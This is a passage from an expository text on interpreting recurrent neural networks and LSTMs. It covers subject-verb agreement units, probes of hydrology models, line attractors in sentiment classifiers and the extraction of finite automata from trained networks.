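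But those patterns involved groups of units. In text and biological sequences, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. When they trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. The same architecture was easier to interpret when trained on more regular data, so at least part of the difficulty comes from what the network has to learn.

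In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) used a tool called RNNVis to measure how much each word changed each unit's cell state on average. They found that most words changed almost every unit, and that a single unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. This is a serious obstacle to labelling units one by one, since a unit that reacts to hundreds of words has no obvious label.

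RNNVis groups units with the words that change them most. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, it produced one group of mostly prepositions and another of mostly modal verbs, such as "would" and "could". The changes in an LSTM's units were also smaller and sparser than those in a recurrent network without gates. Most words were found to change almost every unit, but a tiny change may have no effect on the output, so this finding doesn't mean that almost every unit matters for every word.

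Even this coarse view can help improve a network. Ming and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a close relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, to classify Yelp reviews. Strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, so the researchers checked the training data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

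### How one LSTM matches a verb to its subject

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out much of how one LSTM handles this agreement. The network had two layers of 650 units, and other researchers had already trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no specific training in agreement.

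Lakretz and colleagues gave the network the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns in each sentence pattern. They then repeated the tests for each of the 1,300 units, switching off one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero.

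Two units in the second layer had an exceptional effect. In the table, "little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Beginning of the sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun in between ("the boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
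| Both nouns plural ("the boys near the cars") | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |
| Both nouns singular ("the boy near the car") | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| Singular subject directly before the verb ("the boy") | 100% | Little change | Little change |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the network performs little better than chance when the two nouns differ in number. No other unit consistently had this effect.

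The choice of test sentences affected what the ablations revealed. On an existing benchmark of natural sentences, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Someone who used only that benchmark would probably have missed unit 988.

#### What the gates do

To store whether the subject is singular or plural, a unit has to write that value once and then keep it unchanged at the next noun. The table below tracks unit 988 through the beginning of the sentence.

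| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | Open | Shut, which clears the old value | Takes a negative value that stands for "singular" |
| near | Mostly shut | Open | Keeps the value |
| the | Shut | Open | Keeps the value |
| cars | Shut | Open | Keeps the value |

Between the subject and the verb, the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the cell-state update reduces to $c_t \approx c_{t-1}$ and the plural number of "cars" does not enter the cell. The network has to predict the verb right after "cars", and the output gate opens at that step. The stored value then reaches the output layer, where unit 988 has negative weights to singular verb forms. Because the stored value is also negative, the product is positive and "greets" becomes more likely.

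If the subject is plural, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut and unit 776 stores the number in the same way. The two units also suppress each other while active, which helps the network settle on one answer.

The input gate doesn't close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", for example, the grammatical number depends on the second noun, so a unit that closed its input gate straight after "school" would store singular instead of plural.

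#### What controls the gates

For this to work, the gates need a signal that the network is still between the subject and its verb. To find the source of that signal, the researchers fitted a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden state. They chose the words so that depth did not simply follow from position in the sentence. The regression explained about 85% of the variation in depth on sentences not used to fit it, and it gave a small set of units unusually large weights.

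Switching off this whole set reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. The researchers compared this drop with the effect of switching off each of 1,000 random sets of the same size. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five cases they report and borderline in the fifth.

The activity of one member of the set, unit 1150, consistently rises between the subject and the main verb and drops right after the verb, even if another verb comes in between. Unit 1150 has the most extreme weights of any unit feeding the relevant gates of units 776 and 988. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. So while unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut. When it turns negative after the verb, it does the opposite, and the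 number units can store something new.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the two number units. When the researchers switched it off in their test of all 1,300 units, accuracy did not consistently fall to chance. Other units can probably perform part of its function.

#### A second code for short distances

Removing the number units did little harm when the subject was next to the verb, so the network must also store number somewhere else. The researchers trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it at each later word. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

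The classifier did well for several words, but its score fell to about 0 around "cars". A score of 0 means it was consistently wrong, not that the information had disappeared. The activity pattern now represented the number of "cars". These units keep only the number of the latest noun, which is enough in "the boy greets" but misleading in "the boy near the cars greets".

The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The long-range units nearly always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Interference from the short-range units might explain those mistakes, but the researchers did not test this, so the study explains the network's correct long-distance agreement better than its errors.

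For this one skill, the account is close to a full mechanistic explanation. It identifies where the network stores the number, how the gates protect it and how it reaches the output. Ablation supports the central part of the account, which did not require retraining or redesigning the network. This is direct evidence for the view that the opacity is a gap in current tools, though only for a small part of what the network can do.

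### Testing the explanation on nested sentences

A correct explanation should predict behaviour it was not built to explain. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested such a prediction in Italian.

They first checked whether the English network was a special case. They examined an existing Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more from different random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important number unit showed the same pattern of gates. Seven of the 19 stored singular and plural in one unit, as values of opposite sign, instead of in separate units. In every network, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. A similarly small group of units stored grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives have to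 match.

With so few units available, the network should have trouble storing the number of two subjects at once. In "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", "know" agrees with "boys" and "watches" agrees with "father". While the number units are storing the plural of "boys", they can't also store the singular of "father". The short-range units can't keep it either, because "tree" will overwrite whatever they store.

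The researchers therefore predicted that the network would do well on the outer verb, "know", and badly on the inner one, "watches", even though "know" is much further from its subject.

They tested 4,096 sentences of each type, and the prediction held. When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. In most of its errors on the inner verb, it used the number of the outer subject, which the number unit was storing.

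Two comparisons support this explanation. When nothing separated the inner subject from its verb, as in "the boys that the father watches know", the network made fewer errors, presumably because the short-range units could help. When the two clauses were consecutive rather than nested, it made almost no errors. The number unit returned to its baseline after the first verb and could then store the second subject's number.

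The researchers gave the same types of sentence to 61 Italian speakers, who also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But their accuracy stayed slightly above chance where the network's fell below it.

An attribution for one sentence could not have produced this prediction, because it would not show that the network has only one long-range store for number. However, Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in the Italian networks, so their replication supports the account of how number is stored but not the account of what controls the gates.

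### Reading the memory with a probe

Much of what an LSTM stores is spread over many units, so switching them off one at a time may not reveal it. A probe looks at the whole state at once. Suppose a hydrologist has daily records of soil moisture for a river basin. She can run a trained LSTM over the same days, save the cell state for each day, and fit a linear formula:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot c_t + b$$

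Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the estimate of soil moisture, $w$ gives each unit a weight and $b$ is a constant. The fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the LSTM. If the formula also works on days she left out of the fitting, the cell state contains information about soil moisture. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real values that the estimates account for. The regression that led to unit 1150 was a probe of this kind.

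Probes can also help decide between two accounts of how a network solves a problem. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, used them on networks that worked out nested arithmetic, such as 8 − (5 − 2). One method keeps a running total. It has 3 after reading "8 − (5" and then adds 2, because the minus sign outside the bracket reverses the one inside. Another method stores the 8 and works out the bracket first, so its current value at the same point is 5. A probe can be trained to predict each of these values at every step. The hidden states of a GRU fitted the running total better.

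#### Snow and soil moisture

Hydrologists have used similar methods to test whether LSTMs learn to represent the water stores that conventional river models include by design. Snow and wet soil hold water and release it later, so a network that predicts streamflow well may need to track something like these stores in its memory.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained LSTMs to predict streamflow from weather in two river basins, one with significant snow and one without. They compared the cell states with estimates of the water held in snow and soil. Some units followed these estimates closely, although the networks had been trained only to predict streamflow.

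Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, extended the idea to basins across Great Britain. They trained an LSTM to predict streamflow from rainfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). The LSTM was never trained to predict soil moisture or snow. The researchers fitted linear probes to its cell state and reported $R^2$ values above 0.8. The results held when they retrained the LSTM from different starting weights.

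This partly answers the forecaster's question about how her model retains information about winter snow. An accurate probe for snow shows that the model holds this information, and the probe's weights suggest which units to examine. The probe doesn't show which gates release the information during the thaw, or whether the predicted spring rise depends on it.

Such a probe might also succeed for a less interesting reason. Soil moisture depends largely on past rain and temperature, and the LSTM receives both. A network that kept only a rough average of recent rain would contain some information about soil moisture without representing it as a separate store. One can check this by fitting the same regression to recent weather directly, or to the states of an untrained LSTM. If the trained network's states give much better estimates, training must have added something. Lees and colleagues compared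 their probes with several benchmarks and concluded that the LSTM learned something like the soil stores in conventional models.

The concept-distillation method for flood prediction is meant to cover more of an LSTM's memory than a probe for a single quantity does. It would still take an intervention to show that the network uses the distilled concepts.

### Why a readable memory may still be unexplained

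A probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, an LSTM unit could store last week's temperature perfectly while its output gate is always shut. A probe on the cell state could read the temperature with an $R^2$ of 1. But the other units, the gates and the next layer receive only the hidden state, where this unit is always zero, so removing it would change no prediction.

Lakretz and colleagues point out that probes give only indirect evidence about how a network works. A stronger test is to change the information in the network's state and check whether the output changes as expected. Researchers did this after probing an LSTM-based agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

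A failed probe is also hard to interpret. A linear probe may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, and a probe fitted at one step may fail at another because the pattern's meaning has changed. The classifier for the short-range number units failed in this way at "cars".

The individual units that are easiest to label may not be the ones that matter most. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers and found that how selectively a unit responded to one class of image was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without it.

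Those networks were not LSTMs, but the result suggests caution about units identified only by how their activations look, such as the line-length counter. This concern applies less to units 776 and 988, because the researchers found them by ablation and worked out their meaning afterwards. But if ten units store the same information, ablating them one at a time may not hurt performance, and each will look unimportant.

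The larger objection is that most units still have no label. The two number units, unit 1150 and the ten short-range units make up 13 of the English network's 1,300 units, or 1%. The other syntax units had no easily interpretable behaviour. The labelled units account for only one grammatical skill, and the network also has to predict names, dates and topics. Lakretz and colleagues contrast number, which is stored in a few units, with meaning, which language models usually represent across many units.

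Sparse autoencoders are an obvious tool to try on the rest. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's state from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

$$h_t \approx \sum_k a_{t,k} \, d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a pattern across all the units, and most of the strengths $a_{t,k}$ are zero at any given step. If the method works well, each pattern has a clearer meaning than any single unit, even when every unit takes part in many patterns. Researchers have applied this method extensively to transformers but have published very little on applying it to LSTMs.

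The method may need adapting for LSTMs. Every unit in an LSTM has its own forget gate, so a pattern spread over 50 units passes through 50 different gates at each step. The pattern keeps its shape only if those gates have similar values. A dictionary learned from separate time steps would show which patterns are present, but not how the gates preserve them or turn one into another.

Gating might also make features easier to find. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that it makes an LSTM more likely to store simple features in single units, because a gate acts directly only on its own unit. If they are right, ablation may be enough to find features like grammatical number, and sparse autoencoders would be most useful for meanings spread across many units. Until someone has tried sparse autoencoders on a well-studied LSTM, the 99% of units without a label are only weak evidence that the network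 cannot be understood.

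## Can the network's changing state be reduced to a simple rule?

Most of an LSTM's units have no label, but it may be possible to explain the network without labelling them. At any step, the values of all the units define a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and each new word moves that point. If the point follows a simple path and each word moves it in a regular way, a short rule could describe what hundreds of units do together.

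This approach treats the network as a dynamical system, meaning anything whose next state follows from its current state and input by a fixed rule:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $h$ is everything the network carries forward (in an LSTM, the hidden state and the cell state), and $F$ is the whole set of gate equations.

### Resting points and the length of memory

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A pendulum hanging straight down is at a stable fixed point, because the effect of a small push fades. A pendulum balanced upright is at an unstable one. An LSTM that is reading text receives a new input at every step and never rests, so researchers look for its fixed points with the input set to zero. They take a state that the network visited while reading real text and adjust it to make this quantity as small as possible:

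$$q = \frac{1}{N} \| h - F(h, 0) \|^2$$

$N$ is the number of coordinates in the state, so $q$ is the average squared distance that a coordinate moves in one step without input. A state with $q$ very close to zero is nearly a fixed point. Repeating the search from many starting states gives a map of the states where the network stays nearly still.

The next step is to linearise the network, which means replacing $F$ near a fixed point $h^*$ with a straight-line approximation. If $\Delta h$ is the state's displacement from $h^*$, then:

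$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{rec} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{inp} x_t$$

The two matrices are Jacobians, or tables of rates of change. Each entry of $J^{rec}$ is the rate at which one coordinate of the next state changes with one coordinate of the current state. Each entry of $J^{inp}$ is the rate at which one coordinate of the next state changes with one coordinate of the input.

The length of the network's memory can then be read from $J^{rec}$. In certain directions, called eigenvectors, a small displacement keeps its direction from step to step and only changes in size. The factor by which it changes is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps the displacement has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$, and it falls to about 37% of its original size after this many steps:

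$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\log |\lambda|} \right|$$

| Eigenvalue | Memory length τ, in words | Share of a displacement left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 9.5 | Practically none |
| 0.99 | About 100 | 17% |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 | 84% |

In a single unit with constant gates and no feedback from its hidden state, $\lambda$ would equal the forget gate's value. In a real layer, the units affect one another, and the eigenvalues show how long the whole layer retains a pattern.

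A network with only one stable fixed point eventually forgets everything. To store a quantity such as a running total, it needs a range of fixed points. A line attractor is a continuous row of them. The network's state near this line behaves like a marble in a level gutter, which rolls back if pushed up the side but stays where it stops if pushed along the gutter. At each point on a line attractor, the eigenvalue for the direction along the line is about 1, and those for the other directions are smaller.

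### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate networks (a simpler gated design) and "vanilla" recurrent networks, which have no gates. Their data were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that performed best on validation data.

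The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units looked impossible to interpret when plotted over time. The researchers ran 1,000 test reviews through the network and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. In an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more directions, so training produced the simpler structure.

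For each review, the network's state started near the middle of this reduced space and drifted towards one end. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it. This resembles a line attractor, so the researchers tested for the properties a line attractor would have.

With the input switched off, the network's state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. A search found about 500 near-fixed points, all with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, lying along a one-dimensional curve. The curve lined up with the network's output weights, so each position on it corresponds to a degree of positive or negative sentiment. The slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the rest faded faster. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry information from the beginning of a typical review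 to the end.

The linear approximation also gives the effect of a single word on the final state. For a word $k$ steps before the end, the effect along the slowest direction is:

$$\lambda_1^k \, r_1 \, (\ell_1^\top J^{inp} x)$$

The part in brackets is one number. The vector $\ell_1$ picks out the part of the word's push that the network retains, and $r_1$ is the direction the state moves as a result. Across the fixed points, positive and negative words had scores of opposite sign, neutral words scored near zero, and $r_1$ pointed along the curve. Because $\lambda_1$ is close to 1, a word's position in the review hardly matters. The LSTM roughly adds up a score for each word. Attribution would be easy under this rule, because each word has its own term and no later gate multiplies it.

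#### How accurate is the linear rule?

To check the approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the one predicted by the linear rule at the nearest fixed point. The error for a single step was around 10% of the size of the state, but these errors accumulate over a whole review until the predicted and actual states diverge. A classifier that used the linearised rule was much less accurate than the LSTM, so the rule describes each step fairly well but cannot replace the network.

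A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so a linear model can handle the task. The linearised version therefore failed because its small errors built up. A bag-of-words model, which adds up word weights and ignores word order, also did well. The table gives test accuracy for all the networks.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
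| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| Update-gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |

#### Evidence against an architectural limit

The researchers found much the same line attractor in almost every combination of architecture and dataset. If gates made LSTMs inherently harder to explain, this method should have worked better on the vanilla networks, which have no gates. But the clearest exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. This is close to the comparison needed to test the architectural claim, because the tasks and method were the same and the accuracy was similar. It is incomplete because the 10% error is for the Yelp LSTM and there is no matching figure for the vanilla networks.

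The task may have made this result almost inevitable. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent architectures, so there was little benefit in learning a more complicated solution. The study is good evidence that gates don't prevent researchers from finding a simple solution when a network has learned one, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that have no simple solution.

### How "not" changes the next word

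Adding up word scores would get "not bad" wrong, since both words usually count against a product. On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by about two percentage points, so they were probably doing more than adding up word scores. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) investigated this in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, working mainly on a GRU and repeating several of the analyses on an LSTM. When they shuffled the words in each review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, which left it close to the bag-of-words model.

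The first experiment used an invented language with known correct answers. Its ordinary words were worth between −2 and 2 points, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to keep the running total developed a line attractor, as expected. Ordinary words moved the state along the line. "Extremely" pushed it off the line for one step and "not" for four, exactly as long as each word's effect was supposed to last.

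To find such modifiers in real reviews without choosing them by hand, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J^{inp}$, the network's sensitivity to whatever comes next. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

After one of these words, the state left the line and drifted back over 5 to 10 steps. During that time, the network responded differently to other words. After "not", positive words counted for less and negative words pushed the prediction upwards. Two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these movements away from the line, with negating words on one side and intensifying words on the other. The effect faded with an average time constant of 2.6 words in one dimension and 4.3 in the other.

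To test whether the GRU depended on this region, the researchers removed the sideways part of the state at every step. The network stopped taking context into account but still added up the ordinary word scores. This ablation, which removed a direction in the state instead of a unit, gives the explanation causal support.

The sideways movements did not appear in the two directions of greatest variance. An analysis that kept only those directions would have captured most of the variance but left out how the network handles "not". A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

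The analysis also found two effects that nobody had been looking for. The GRU's starting state acted like the word "extremely", so the first words of a review counted for more. Removing this effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. The last words also counted for more, because each word's effect was strongest at first and took about 50 steps to settle. When the researchers added 50 blank steps to the end of each review, the GRU got another 20 reviews wrong.

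#### Building the rule into a simpler model

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added what they had learned to a bag-of-words model. Each word keeps its usual weight but also has extra weights that switch on after a modifier and fade exponentially. The extended model has 400 modifiers and separate effects for the beginning and end of a review.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Extended bag of words | GRU | LSTM |
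|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.57% | 95.63% | 95.84% | 95.05% |
| IMDB | 89.47% | 90.75% | 89.63% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the extended model closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU and did better than the LSTM. On IMDB, it closed about 60% of the gap to the LSTM, which was the best recurrent network on that dataset. Both results suggest that a short description can recover much of what these networks learned. But two equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so a stricter test would compare their answers review by review.

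The LSTM's modifiers looked very similar to the GRU's, with the same split between negating and intensifying words. The vanilla network had no clear region for modifiers and could not handle "not" properly. The researchers suspect that vanilla networks can do this in principle but are hard to train. In this case, the gated networks learned something more complicated than the ungated one, and the researchers could still explain it.

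### From two classes to many

A network that sorts text into two classes needs to track only one number, the balance of evidence between them. With $N$ classes it needs $N-1$ numbers. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) summarises earlier work on text classification that found attractors with $N-1$ dimensions. These attractors form a simplex, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

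The three researchers tested whether this holds for requests to a voice assistant, such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison". Their dataset has seven intents, including getting the weather, playing music and rating a book, so they expected six dimensions. They trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs in a range of sizes, with ten training runs for each combination. The number of dimensions depended on the size of the network's layers, and some networks used fewer than six without losing accuracy.

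The fixed points didn't match the simplex either. One GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points for the seven intents, and a vanilla network with 10 units had five. There were also saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in at least one, so they can act as junctions between stable points. Yet the states at the end of each sentence formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, so at least some clusters can't be at a stable fixed point of their own. Requests are short, so the network may answer before its state settles.

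Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found the seven clusters in an LSTM too, but list fixed points only for vanilla networks and GRUs. Their results show that the findings from sentiment analysis don't apply unchanged even to another small classification task.

### When the resting points miss the mechanism

A network can also compute far from any resting point. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) fed random noise into vanilla recurrent networks, not LSTMs, and trained them to produce outputs with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. Such a model switches at random between a few discrete states, each of which makes some outputs more likely than others.

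Without input, the trained networks always collapsed to a single fixed point, not to a separate stable point for each of the model's states, as might be expected. With noise, the state travelled around a closed loop, moving slowly through regions that each favoured a particular output and quickly between them. A search for fixed points at zero input would have found only the single point and missed this mechanism.

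Torre and colleagues had to use other methods to explain the switching. In a network of 150 units trained on a two-state model, they found two groups of three "kick neurons" that stay silent while the state remains in one slow region. Larger groups of units accumulate noise until it activates one of these groups, which pushes the state into the other slow region. When they silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed stuck in one region. When they doubled the neurons' activity, the state overshot its target. The explanation is detailed and has causal support, but the kick neurons depend on an activation function with a sharp threshold at zero. An LSTM's gates open and close smoothly, so an LSTM might solve the same problem differently.

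LSTMs may not settle either, depending on how long they are trained. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mainly reviews recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed, but it includes a short survey of LSTMs that draws largely on one study. The survey describes a test in which an LSTM reads a text, such as a film review, and then runs without input as two copies whose hidden states differ very slightly. The network is in an ordered phase if the copies converge and a chaotic one if they drift apart. When the LSTM was trained without explicit regularisation (a restraint on the size of the weights), its weights grew and it crossed between order and chaos several times. It did best on validation data at the first crossing and was mostly chaotic after that.

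A line of stable resting points can't describe a chaotic network. The sentiment networks that settled onto such a line had been selected for their validation results, and they might have been harder to analyse after much longer training. The chaos test gives little information about what a network has learned. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, also treat LSTMs as dynamical systems and group them with models that update their state in discrete steps, but this grouping doesn't explain any particular trained network.

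### From classifiers to forecasts and language

Setting the input to zero was a reasonable choice for sentiment, because most words in a review are neutral. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tried the average of all the word vectors, which was almost zero, and got the same results. The choice is harder to defend for a flood model. Forecasters often rescale their inputs so that zero means average weather, and in many river basins an average day is too warm for snow. The fixed points would then describe a river after endless average days. A forecaster could still use the eigenvalues to estimate how many days the model's memory lasts under those conditions, but not to learn how the model handles a thaw.

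The linear rule is also a poor fit for how an LSTM overwrites its memory. In the network that matches verbs to subjects, the word "boy" shuts the forget gate of unit 988 and clears the old value. The size of that change depends on the word and the stored value together. A single linear rule can't express this because it has separate terms for the state and the input. The account of "not" includes such an interaction, in which the state left by one word changes the effect of the next, but it covers only a few dimensions and a few words at a time.

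It is unclear whether anyone has produced a comparable account of a full LSTM language model. The simplex would not extend to one, because choosing among 50,000 possible next words would take 49,999 dimensions, far more than the 1,300 units in the network that contains the number units. The method might still work on parts of such a model. For example, unit 988 holds its value between a subject and its verb, like a direction with an eigenvalue near 1. But a fixed-point search at zero input would find this memory only if the unit's gates also preserved it when no words were coming in.

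## Can a trained LSTM be replaced by an automaton or a program?

Another way to explain a network is to replace it with a simpler machine that gives the same answers. The simplest candidate is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. The automaton accepts a sequence if it ends in a state designated as accepting.

The automaton below accepts sequences that contain an even number of 1s. It starts in Even, which is its only accepting state.

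| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

On the sequence 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it rejects the sequence. These two rows cover sequences of any length. If an LSTM always matched the table's answer, the table would completely describe the LSTM's behaviour. Marzouk (2020) argues in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that such a table would be useful in practice because software engineers already have tools for checking automata.

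### Dividing the state space into boxes

Researchers have worked on extracting automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s, according to the review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. A method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996 cuts each unit's range into equal intervals, which divides the state space into boxes, and treats each box as a state of the automaton. Starting from the box that contains the network's initial state, the method feeds in every possible symbol and records which box the network lands in. It repeats this from each new box until it finds no more. Other researchers recorded the states a network visited and grouped them with a clustering algorithm.

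With two intervals per unit, a network of 8 units has 256 boxes. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks of that size (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*). A network of 50 units has about a million billion boxes.

### Does the automaton belong to the network or the observer?

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that an extracted machine may depend more on how the researcher groups the network's states than on what the network computes. Two states count as the same machine state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and states that the researcher groups together may not meet that condition.

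To show this, Kolen ran a network with three recurrent units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The network's output was A when the first unit was negative and B otherwise. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of that boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network visits. Smaller boxes would only delay the split. The extracted machine's next state would seem random, although the network is deterministic.

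Kolen's second example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "l" or "r" for the side it is on. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of every speed together form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because the automaton would have to remember an unlimited number of r's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a language from a more complex class. Kolen conceded that this doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the automaton and will discard the network.

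Some researchers, including Das and Mozer, responded by building networks that learn discrete states during training. Others tried to establish when extraction from an ordinary network can be trusted. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its states like those of the smallest automaton for the task, so the automaton describes the network's internal organization as well as its answers. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that even tiny noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. That result is less relevant to an LSTM on a digital computer, which repeats its calculations exactly.

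A researcher cannot tell from either theorem whether a particular network is performing a finite-state computation. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) proposed testing this by extracting the automaton on a coarse grid and again on a finer one. If the automaton stays the same size, it probably reflects the network's computation. If it keeps growing, the network is probably performing a computation that no finite automaton can match.

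Researchers trained seven small recurrent networks, each with two units and no LSTM gates, on the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1. One network gave a 2-state automaton on both grids. For another, the largest automaton grew from 341 states to 881. Four of the networks eventually passed the test, and the other three still failed after 10,000 rounds of training.

The change could be abrupt. After one network had already learned its training data, one more round of training moved its weights by a total distance of 0.004, and the largest automaton that Blair and Pollack could extract shrank from 2,564 states to 4. Two networks with almost identical weights can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to explain.

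This answers Kolen well for two units, but the finer grid already had 250,000 points, and a similar grid over the state space of a typical LSTM would be too large to compute.

### Learning the automaton by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's method doesn't need a grid chosen in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher, in this case the trained network. A membership query tests whether the teacher accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a complete candidate automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

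Running the network easily answers membership queries. Suppose an LSTM has learned to accept sequences with an even number of 1s. L* first queries the empty sequence, "0" and "1". The network accepts the first two and rejects the third, so L* needs a second state, reached after a 1. After querying "10" and "11", it can propose the Even and Odd table.

Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many sequences to compare, and for some recurrent networks the question is undecidable. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rough automaton from the network's states, which at first treats the entire state space as one region. Their program then explores both automata in parallel, one symbol at a time, looking for conflicts.

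In the parity example there is a conflict as soon as the program reads a 1. The proposed automaton has moved from Even to Odd, but the network's state is still in the only region there is. To settle the conflict, the program runs the relevant sequences through the network itself:

- If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton, the sequence is a counterexample. L* uses it to build a larger automaton.
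- If the network agrees with the proposed automaton, the region is too coarse. The program splits it and starts exploring again.

Most splits add a single region, but the first cuts along up to ten dimensions at once, because the program might otherwise stop too early with a very small, wrong automaton. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

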